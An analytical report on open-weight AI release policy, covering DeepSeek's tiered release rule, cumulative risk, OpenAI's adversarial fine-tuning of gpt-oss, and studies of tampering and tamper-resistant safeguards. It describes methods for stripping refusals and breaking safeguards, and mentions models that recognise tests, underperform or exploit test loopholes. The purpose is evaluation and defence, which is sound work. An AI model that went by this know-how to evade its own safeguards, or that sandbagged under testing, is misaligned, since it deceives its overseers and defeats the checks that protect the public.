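A baseline that includes closed models can change, because their developers can tighten guardrails after release. If another company has published weights on the grounds that a closed model was easy to abuse, those weights will remain available after the closed model's developer has fixed the problem.

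Test scores also leave out cost. AISI estimates that the same simulated attack costs almost forty times as much with GLM-5.2 as with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A new model that is somewhat weaker than the best open one could still increase the number of attacks if it is far cheaper to run or small enough to run on a laptop.

### DeepSeek's rule

DeepSeek built its release policy on comparisons of this kind. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy in the transparency section of its website. The document was gone the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on copies saved by social media users. The report gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by every detail.

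DeepSeek says in the summary that it will keep publishing weights and does not regard openness itself as a risk. It covers the same four risk areas as Tse and colleagues. In each area, its staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. That distinction is useful for loss of control but less reassuring about deliberate misuse of open weights, because a user can retrain a model to do things it was not inclined to do.

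DeepSeek assesses the hosted service and the public download separately. Permission to offer a model through the website or programming interface does not extend to releasing its weights, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). A model could therefore be approved for DeepSeek's own servers but never become available for download. DeepSeek writes that the question is more often through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

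To decide how closely to examine a candidate, DeepSeek compares it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, reports that DeepSeek makes the comparison separately in each risk area and does not use overall rankings. This is sensible because a model with mediocre general scores may still be unusually good at breaking into computers. Separate comparisons also mean that one model can fall into different tiers in different areas. The strictest tier would presumably have to govern a public download, since publishing the weights would also release the model's cyber abilities.

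| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier set | Complete a red-line analysis; apply safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release; test without guardrails; consider a staged release; obtain the ethics committee's approval |
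| L3 | Level with or above the frontier set | Show through a red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, and record it; obtain the ethics committee's approval |

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) is the fullest press account of these conditions. According to other accounts, DeepSeek will test every model it considers releasing for download without the model's guardrails, including those that end up in L1.

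At L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if a red-line analysis shows that the residual risk (the risk left after counting the safeguards that will still work) is far enough from a red line. Comparison with other models is no longer enough, so a developer following the rule cannot justify publication by pointing to an equally capable closed model. It could still publish a frontier model if it found a sufficient margin, perhaps because all frontier models were weak in that area.

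DeepSeek takes its five red lines, which span the four areas, from Framework 2.0. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek defines the risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, which are three of the four dimensions that Tse and colleagues propose for open weights. The fourth, societal resilience, is missing, so a reader of the policy can't tell how DeepSeek would account for better or worse defences. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek also acknowledges that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and a young international discussion. 程 also leaves open how DeepSeek will put a number on the margin.

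For each kind of harm, DeepSeek combines its test results with a risk model and records five things:

- how severe the harm would be
- how likely it is
- how uncertain the estimate is, and why
- the marginal contribution of the release
- its cumulative contribution

DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the residual risk is unacceptable. It may pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

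The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Approval is therefore internal, and some of the people who give it have jobs that depend on releasing models. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

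### Where the tiers are hard to apply

The boundaries between tiers are less sharp than they look in a table. If one model solves 35 of 70 tasks on a test and another solves 38, the difference could easily be luck. When a candidate's results could fit either of two tiers, a cautious developer would put it in the higher one, and would repeat the test or add harder tasks before moving it down.

Differences in testing effort can distort the comparison as much as luck can. If a developer works hard to get the best out of the reference models but tests its own model casually, a dangerous candidate can look like L1. Comparing with closed models introduces the opposite error. A closed model that refuses most of the dangerous tasks will score below its true ability, so the candidate will reach L3 too easily. This error is on the side of safety. However, if the developer wants to know what attackers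 can already do, the low score caused by refusals is close to the right answer.

DeepSeek's frontier set serves mainly to trigger the strictest conditions when a model reaches it. A model below it still needs a red-line analysis. Including closed models in the baseline could nevertheless do harm at L2. An L2 model may be far better than anything attackers can download, yet it faces milder conditions than an L3 model because some company has a stronger one behind guardrails. In April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just moved well ahead, an open-weight model slightly behind them in cyberattack would have been L2 under this rule. Publishing it would have greatly increased the capability available to anyone without access to the closed models.

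A model can also drop to a lower tier without becoming safer. Suppose a candidate matches the closed frontier in January, which puts it in L3. In March a closed developer launches a better model, and the candidate drops to L2, although attackers have gained little that they can use freely. Later another company releases a stronger open-weight model, and the candidate drops to L1. Because open models trail by only months, both drops could happen within a year. The drop from L2 to L1 is partly justified, because the candidate's marginal risk has fallen. The drop from L3 to L2 is much less justified, and a developer could take advantage of it by waiting to release.

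### Other Chinese developers

Alibaba and Tencent announced in late 2026 that they would reduce the cyberattack ability of their advanced models to limit the danger of publishing the weights, according to 观察者网. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that both have released models weakened in this way. Neither account describes a rule at either company for deciding when to withhold weights, or mentions a comparable step by Moonshot AI.

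A developer can combine weakening a model with comparing it to others. Under DeepSeek's rule, a model with less cyber ability would fall into a lower tier in that area, provided that retraining does not restore the ability. A developer who relies on the reduction needs to test whether retraining reverses it before claiming the lower tier.

Even a partial written rule is unusual among these companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers in October 2026 and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models, according to the same Bulgarian article. Having so few published results also makes comparison harder, because anyone building a reference set of open models will often have to download the models and run the tests themselves.

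### Small additions and a large total

The main weakness of marginal risk is that each release can look harmless compared with the last one while total risk grows. If twelve successive releases each add 5% to the strongest open model's capability, the last will be about 1.8 times (1.05<sup>12</sup>) as capable as the strongest open model before the series began.

The danger may grow faster than the capability. In the earlier example, an unaided group succeeds at a five-step attack 10 times in a million. If every release raises the chance of success at each step by 5% of its current value, the first release adds about 3 successes per million attempts and the twelfth adds about 40. Each of the twelve releases stays below the limit of 50 per million, but together they add about 177, and the total added passes the limit with the eighth release.

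Real progress is less regular than this, and a 5% better test score does not correspond exactly to a 5% better chance at every step. But risk could still build up across the releases even if all twelve developers estimated their own marginal risk correctly, published truthfully and stayed within the limit. If they were twelve different companies, no single company would be responsible for most of the increase.

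DeepSeek's rule deals with part of this. Every model in the series would be better than the strongest open one at the time, so each would be L2 and need a red-line analysis. The weak point is L1, because once the twelfth model is public, any company could publish a model 1.79 times as capable as the original and still be in L1, where the press accounts mention only the ordinary assessment. In effect, whoever released the strongest open model, however recklessly, would set the level below which DeepSeek requires no red-line analysis. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable residual risk still applies to L1 models, but a developer is less likely to discover such a risk without the analysis.

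Another difficulty is that marginal risk suits misuse better than loss of control. An attacker who already has one good tool gains little from a second, and Kapoor and colleagues limit their definition of marginal risk to intentional misuse. But a second AI system that escaped control would not replace the first, and both could do damage at once. A model that is no more dangerous than an existing one may therefore still add its full share of loss-of-control risk, which makes DeepSeek's L1 tier harder to justify for that kind of risk.

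### Keeping the total in view

A fixed red line stays the same when another developer releases a stronger model. In the example, a red line at 50 added successes per million would have prevented the eighth release, however small its own contribution. DeepSeek applies a fixed red line from L2 upwards. It could address the gap in L1 by requiring the analysis for every model once the strongest open model comes near a red line.

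Withholding a model does little to protect anyone if an exact duplicate is already public, and the careful developer loses users to a careless one. But few models are exact duplicates, and a cheaper or smaller one can still bring in new attackers. The availability of similar models is also a weaker reason to release another before the red line has been crossed than after. If the developers of the eighth and later models had all stopped, the total would have stayed below the limit, so a red line is most effective when several companies observe the same one.

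A developer can also freeze the baseline, comparing each candidate with the models and tools available on a chosen date instead of with the latest release. With a baseline from before the first of the twelve releases, the eighth developer would have found an addition of 60 per million instead of its own 15. Open-weight models are well suited to this because testers can run the same model again years later. Closed models are less suitable because their developers regularly retire them, which Kapoor and colleagues criticise for making research hard to reproduce.

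A frozen baseline also has drawbacks. The eighth developer has to answer for risk that the previous seven added, and the baseline becomes unrealistic as defences improve and people get used to working with newer models. Somebody must therefore update it from time to time, and each update may exclude from later comparisons all the risk that has built up since the last one.

For that reason, reviewers should decide whether the cumulative risk is still tolerable before an update resets the count to zero. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that DeepSeek plans to review its policy at least once a year, and whenever regulation or its own risk management needs change significantly. A review of the policy is not quite the same as a review of the cumulative risk, and a yearly date could also be too late. If the twelve releases came out monthly, a review at the end of the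 year would come four releases after the total had passed the limit, and nobody could recall any of them. It would be safer to hold a review whenever the risk added since the frozen baseline reached, say, half the limit. In the example, that would happen after the sixth release, when the total stood at about 33 per million.

The cumulative contribution that DeepSeek records for each release could supply the figures, though none of the press accounts gives a limit for it or explains how DeepSeek calculates it. The record would be more useful if other developers also kept one, starting from the same date and covering the same threats, because a company that sees only its own releases cannot calculate a total that includes contributions from eleven others.

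## Testing the model after its safeguards are removed

A comparison between two models depends on the state each is in when tested. An open-weight model that refuses every dangerous question will score zero on a test of such questions, even if it could answer them all once someone removed the refusals. Testers therefore need to evaluate the model in the condition an attacker would use it in. This usually takes a series of tests, each with fewer safeguards or more help than the last.

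### The order of tests

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) divides safeguards into four kinds. A developer can limit what a model can do, for example by leaving documents about biological weapons out of its training data, and can train it to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also put controls around the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and restrict who has access. An open-weight release gives up the controls and access restrictions at once, and attackers can undo the refusal training and, with more effort, some of the limits on ability. The tests remove these safeguards in roughly the order an attacker would.

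| Test | What the testers change | What the result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| As released | Nothing | The least that any user can get from the model |
| Without guardrails | Switch off filters and monitors | What someone gets by running the weights alone |
| With refusals removed | Alter the model so that it complies | What the model can already do for someone who makes it comply |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | Train it further on dangerous tasks | How much a capable attacker could add |
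| With tools | Supply a web browser, a command line or other software | What the model can do as part of a working system |

Each result is a lower bound on the worst case, because testers can only report the harm they managed to find. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about tests that rely on cleverly worded requests. It also applies to adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further to find the most harm that others could cause with its weights. Another team might train the model better and find more harm.

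Testers can also learn from the differences between results. If the score jumps when they remove the model's refusals, the model already had the ability. If it rises only after adversarial fine-tuning, an attacker would need suitable data and some skill to get the same result. If it doesn't rise even then, the model may be close to its limit or the testers may have trained it badly, and they can't tell which from the scores alone.

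Testing in this order can save money because testers can stop once a result crosses the capability threshold, but a low score at an early stage is never a reason to stop. Tools such as a web browser may change the result at every stage, so ideally testers would run each version of the model with and without them instead of adding them only at the end.

Testers can remove refusals by training the model on examples of compliance, by rewarding it for complying, or by editing out the internal pattern associated with refusing, which requires no training. Dombrowski and colleagues found that editing damaged the model's answers to harmless questions less than fine-tuning did. Such damage can make a dangerous model look incapable, so testers should also run the altered model on ordinary tasks and check that it scores about as well as the original.

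### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran most of this sequence on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good equipment for training models, data on dangerous subjects and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

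The researchers first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, training it with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general science questions. They then trained one version further for biology and another for cyberattacks. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was well short of the High threshold in that area and they thought extra training was unlikely to change that.

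### The biology tests

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it practice questions from public sources and OpenAI's collections. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they created more training material for that skill.

They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High for biology. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards. The table shows their findings on four tests alongside expert scores from their paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

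| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
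| ProtocolQA: correcting published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: correcting unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The first row shows why testers remove refusals. OpenAI's released version of gpt-oss scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. On the last two tests, even targeted training left the model below expert level.

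SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available in open models but would not advance them significantly. This conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Without those two models, gpt-oss's marginal contribution would have looked larger. SecureBio finished its analysis too early to include them.

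OpenAI's paper and model card differ on two details. In the paper, the fine-tuned model scores one point higher than o3 on the know-how questions, but in the model card o3 scores higher. According to the paper, its results come from a near-final version of gpt-oss and are not exactly comparable with those in the card. The paper also describes the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile, while the card calls it a consensus. Neither difference affects the conclusion, but anyone using 54% as a threshold would need to know what it measured.

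### The cyberattack tests

To test cyberattack capability, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking exercises and kept professional-level ones for the final test. They also placed it in five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps to reach a goal. They compared it only with the ordinary version of o3, because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

On the professional exercises, OpenAI measured how often a model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3, and its small gain over the original model was within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints.

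Fine-tuning probably achieved so little because there were few easy gains to make. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals changed nothing. The web browser didn't help much either. The model didn't use it in 74% of cases and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

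The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose between several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 tries per exercise. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

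### The study's part in the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release, but they did not make the final judgement, and OpenAI also considered threat models and available safeguards. The study assessed both absolute risk (whether an attacker could bring the model up to High) and marginal risk (whether releasing the model would advance what open models could do). OpenAI holds that the tests for any open-weight release should cover the feasible ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning.

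Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) reports that it made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted nine of those 17 as adopted, while METR's table lists eight.

METR and OpenAI's main unresolved disagreement was over the threshold. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so small differences could have mattered, and doing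 about as well as o3 was not very reassuring. Because OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds, outsiders couldn't tell how much safety margin was left.

METR's review also had a narrow scope and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and a non-disclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took the fine-tuning seriously, but much weaker evidence that the model was safe to release.

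### Limits of the study

OpenAI may have underestimated what attackers could do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools and did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also excluded attackers with more resources than the one they had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which others could misuse.

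The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those as well. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the finding that it added little. It also makes the scores a poor basis for ranking the four models. Most of the biology tests used harmless substitutes for weapons work, so they are only indirect evidence of danger.

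The baselines are now old, since all four comparison models date from the first seven months of 2025. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, the best of them are presumably much more capable than o3. Every model in OpenAI's study failed in the simulated networks, whereas an open-weight model produced the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported in October 2026. This is no criticism of OpenAI's decision, because it could only compare gpt-oss with models that existed at the time. But a developer who repeated the study today would need newer comparison models, because showing that a model was weaker than o3 would reveal very little about its marginal risk.

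### Tampering as a method of testing

Che and colleagues compared testing methods across many small models, whereas OpenAI tested one model in depth. They asked whether tampering with a model, which they defined as changing its weights or its internal activity while it runs, uncovers abilities that rewording requests does not. They likened tampering tests to designing a building for several times the load it will carry.

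Researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge. This produced 65 models that were supposed to have lost hazardous knowledge of biology. The researchers attacked these models with five methods that change only the request and six that tamper with the model itself. They measured the results with a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%.

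The original model scored 70%. The unlearning method with the best trade-off between removing knowledge and preserving other abilities lowered the score to 26%. The most effective rewording of the request raised it only to 28%, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The most effective tampering attack raised the unlearned model's score to 66%.

The other methods gave similar results. The best model from each method reached 27% to 39% with reworded requests, and seven of the eight reached 57% to 71% after tampering. The eighth reached only 36%, but it had trouble writing fluently. Fine-tuning could reverse the unlearning within 16 training steps.

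Tampering may also be an efficient way to test. It needed less computation than the leading automated methods of rewording requests, and fine-tuning usually exposed more than those methods. It is therefore useful for closed models too, because developers who fine-tune their own model get a cautious estimate of what future prompting attacks might extract. Che and colleagues also found that three factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked, which suggests that testers don't need to try every attack.

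But that finding comes mainly from one small model and one subject. Casper and colleagues note that safeguards that withstand some forms of tampering can fail against others, and that researchers don't yet know which attacks a thorough test must include. Small choices, such as how fast the training changes the weights, can also determine whether an attack succeeds. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning and paid less attention to attacks such as merging two models or training a new one to imitate the original. A developer that reports only one unsuccessful attempt at fine-tuning has therefore given very little evidence that its safeguards resist tampering.

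### Measuring the safety gap

The Safety Gap Toolkit is free software that makes such tests easier to repeat. Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. Effective dangerous capability is a model's ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests.

Measuring that directly would require a collection of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such collection, and point out that publishing one could be dangerous. They estimate it from two separate tests instead:

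**Effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on related technical questions × share of dangerous requests the model complies with**

The researchers measured accuracy with an existing set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them harmless in themselves. To measure compliance, they generated 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, which they published without answers.

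Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large model answers 70% of the technical questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 3.5%. If it complies with 90% once its refusals are removed, the score rises to 63%, a gap of 59.5 points. A smaller model with 40% accuracy and the same compliance rates would go from 2% to 36%, a gap of 34 points. The two models look almost equally safe as released, but the larger one scores 27 points higher once refusals are removed.

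Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap was wider in larger models. They removed the Llama models' safeguards by fine-tuning them on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The toolkit can also test for accidental damage by fine-tuning a model on harmless examples.

The formula is rough. A model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would still score about 25%, because random guessing would get some of the multiple-choice answers right. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it complies with as on the technical questions, though those questions measure knowledge better than they measure practical help. On a single machine with eight high-end processors, the toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion weights, so it doesn't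 suit the largest models.

A release decision should depend more on the model's score after its safeguards are removed than on the gap between its scores before and after removal. A model that never refused anything would have no gap and could still be very dangerous. The gap is more useful for judging how much of a model's apparent safety comes from refusals that an attacker can remove.

### How many developers run such tests

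Few developers have published tests of this kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, argues that existing practices were largely designed for closed models and overlook risks specific to open weights. It proposes four approaches to proportional evaluation, numbered PE1 to PE4, to correct this. Its review of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 found that only one met all four and most met none.

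Casper and colleagues claimed more narrowly that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. Consistent with this, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in July 2025 that Meta or Alibaba had tried to remove their models' safeguards during testing, and wrote that DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for its models.

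But Casper and colleagues' paper dates from October 2025, so the claim doesn't cover later releases such as Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines, which has published its own tests. Paskov and colleagues' review runs to April 2026 but counts something different, so it doesn't establish whether gpt-oss was still the only such case by then. Meta and DeepSeek have since adopted policies that commit them to testing open releases without some of their safeguards, but outsiders can assess those tests only if the companies publish the results.

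### How tests can mislead

The most common danger is too little elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance on a test. A developer can get a reassuring score by not trying very hard. One check is to give the model steadily more computing time and plot its scores. If the scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the test hasn't found the model's limit. METR asked for such plots for both biology and cyberattack, and reports that OpenAI provided them for one evaluation, the multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how. OpenAI had several copies of gpt-oss answer each question and took the most popular answer. Adding copies didn't improve the scores, which is mildly reassuring, though a different method might have raised them.

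Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Removing the model's refusals solves part of this problem, but it may not help if the model performs below its ability without openly refusing. Making the test resemble ordinary work and reading through what the model did can help detect this.

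Loopholes can instead inflate scores. For example, a model with a web browser may look up the answers. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking exercises and saw no cheating in those exercises. In some of its biology tests, an automated system flagged suspicious searches so that people could review them.

Tests can be too easy or too hard to be informative. OpenAI stopped reporting results on high-school-level hacking exercises because they no longer revealed much about risk. On OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored 0%, so evaluators couldn't tell which was closest to succeeding. Partly for this reason, OpenAI also ran the same networks with hints. A useful set of tests includes some that current models pass, some they fail, and many in between.

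Published questions can also end up in a model's training data. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench to address this problem. Scientists with doctorates wrote procedures they had used in their own laboratories, made sure the procedures were not available online, and introduced errors for the model to diagnose. But such questions take a lot of expert time. After quality checks, OpenAI had 52 procedures, and it compared models with experts on one question from each.

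### When a difference in scores is only luck

A test of that size can't separate models that are close in ability. Suppose a candidate for release answers 41 of 60 questions correctly and the strongest existing open-weight model answers 36. The scores are 68.3% and 60%, a difference of about 8 points. If the 60 questions are a sample of all those the testers might have asked, and each model's result is independent of the other's, the standard error of the difference is:

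**√(0.683 × 0.317 ÷ 60 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.087, or 8.7 points**

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −9 to +25 points. The candidate might be slightly worse than the existing model or much better, so the scores do not show which is more capable.

Testers can often narrow the interval by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. Suppose the two disagree on only nine questions, with the candidate right on seven and the other model right on two. The interval then narrows to roughly −1 to +18 points, which still includes zero. Running the same 60 questions many times would smooth out variation in each model's answers, but it wouldn't show how the models would have done on different questions.

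Adding questions narrows the interval, but slowly. If results were independent and the percentages stayed the same, each model would need to answer about 250 questions before the interval excluded zero. Testers would need more than 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

A developer who claims that a release adds little has to show that any advantage over what people can already download is small. The lack of a significant difference in the original result doesn't show this, because a very small test would find no significant difference between almost any two models. The upper end of the interval is an advantage of 25 points, so the developer should ask whether an advantage that large would be acceptable. If it wouldn't, the developer needs a larger test. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the interval would run from about +4 to +13 points, which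 would establish that the candidate was better on the test and put a much tighter limit on how much better.

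## Judging safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer may still argue for releasing a model that scores above the capability threshold when tested without its safeguards, by claiming that one safeguard is part of the weights and would be hard for attackers to remove. A reviewer who accepts this argument will estimate a lower residual risk. Whether to accept it depends on what happens to the safeguard after download and how hard the testers tried to break it.

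### What disappears at download

Filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans offer no protection against deliberate misuse, because anyone who runs the weights can do so without them. Casper and colleagues still think filters are worth publishing alongside the weights, and a company that chooses to use the filters will probably have fewer accidents.

Refusal training comes with the weights, but it is easy to undo. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless text to altering a model's internal activity. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that cut the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. They rated the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully compliant, specific and convincing). Every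 model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened.

The 10% limit matters because some attacks damage a model so badly that it agrees to everything but can no longer help anyone. With the limit, the high scores are better evidence of real danger.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024 several groups tried to build safeguards that fine-tuning would not remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, which starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training program repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, checks how much dangerous ability the attack would recover, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would recover less. In simplified form, it tries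 to minimise:

**a × danger recovered by simulated attacks + b × ordinary ability lost**

The numbers a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues did not aim to stop every attacker. They assumed that nobody would spend a large fraction of the original training cost on an attack, since anyone with that budget could train an unprotected model instead. They claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps in one version of their paper and to 5,000 in another.

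In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, using the original code and settings. They changed only the random ordering of the training data and ran each attack five times. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the score expected from guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely. In the repeat, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

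The originally reported scores fell within the range of the new runs, so Tamirisa and colleagues had accurately reported attacks that happened to do poorly. Suppose an attack works one time in five. A tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of finding that the safeguard holds, while an attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance of breaking it (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>).

Other small changes also mattered:

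- **Slower start.** TAR made the first few fine-tuning updates enormous, which wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Qi and colleagues increased the size of the updates gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, then tapered them off, and the attack succeeded consistently.
- **Different wording.** An earlier TAR model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.
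- **Wider checks for damage.** The later TAR model did not have that weakness, but it gave garbled replies to questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on a set of school mathematics problems was about 5%, compared with 74% before TAR.

Later work supports Qi and colleagues. TAR was one of the five hardened versions that failed in Hossain and colleagues' tests, which measured refusals rather than knowledge of biology. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. A developer's own durability figure is therefore weak evidence until somebody else has tried to break the safeguard.

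### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing knowledge from a trained model is difficult, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to avoid teaching it by filtering the training data in two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 91% of the total, passed without further checks. A smaller model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then judge the rest, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. For most of the training, however, the researchers skipped this second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting dangerous text through.

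The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed from the training data. The models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

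O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

The protection failed when the dangerous information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the text can read it without a model, so the model adds little. The argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long laboratory procedure, where a model might combine several papers or explain why a step had failed.

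The attack was also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor per hour. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could run many more, and they expect suitable data to be the real obstacle. The research materials they used, which included relatively harmless documents and test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

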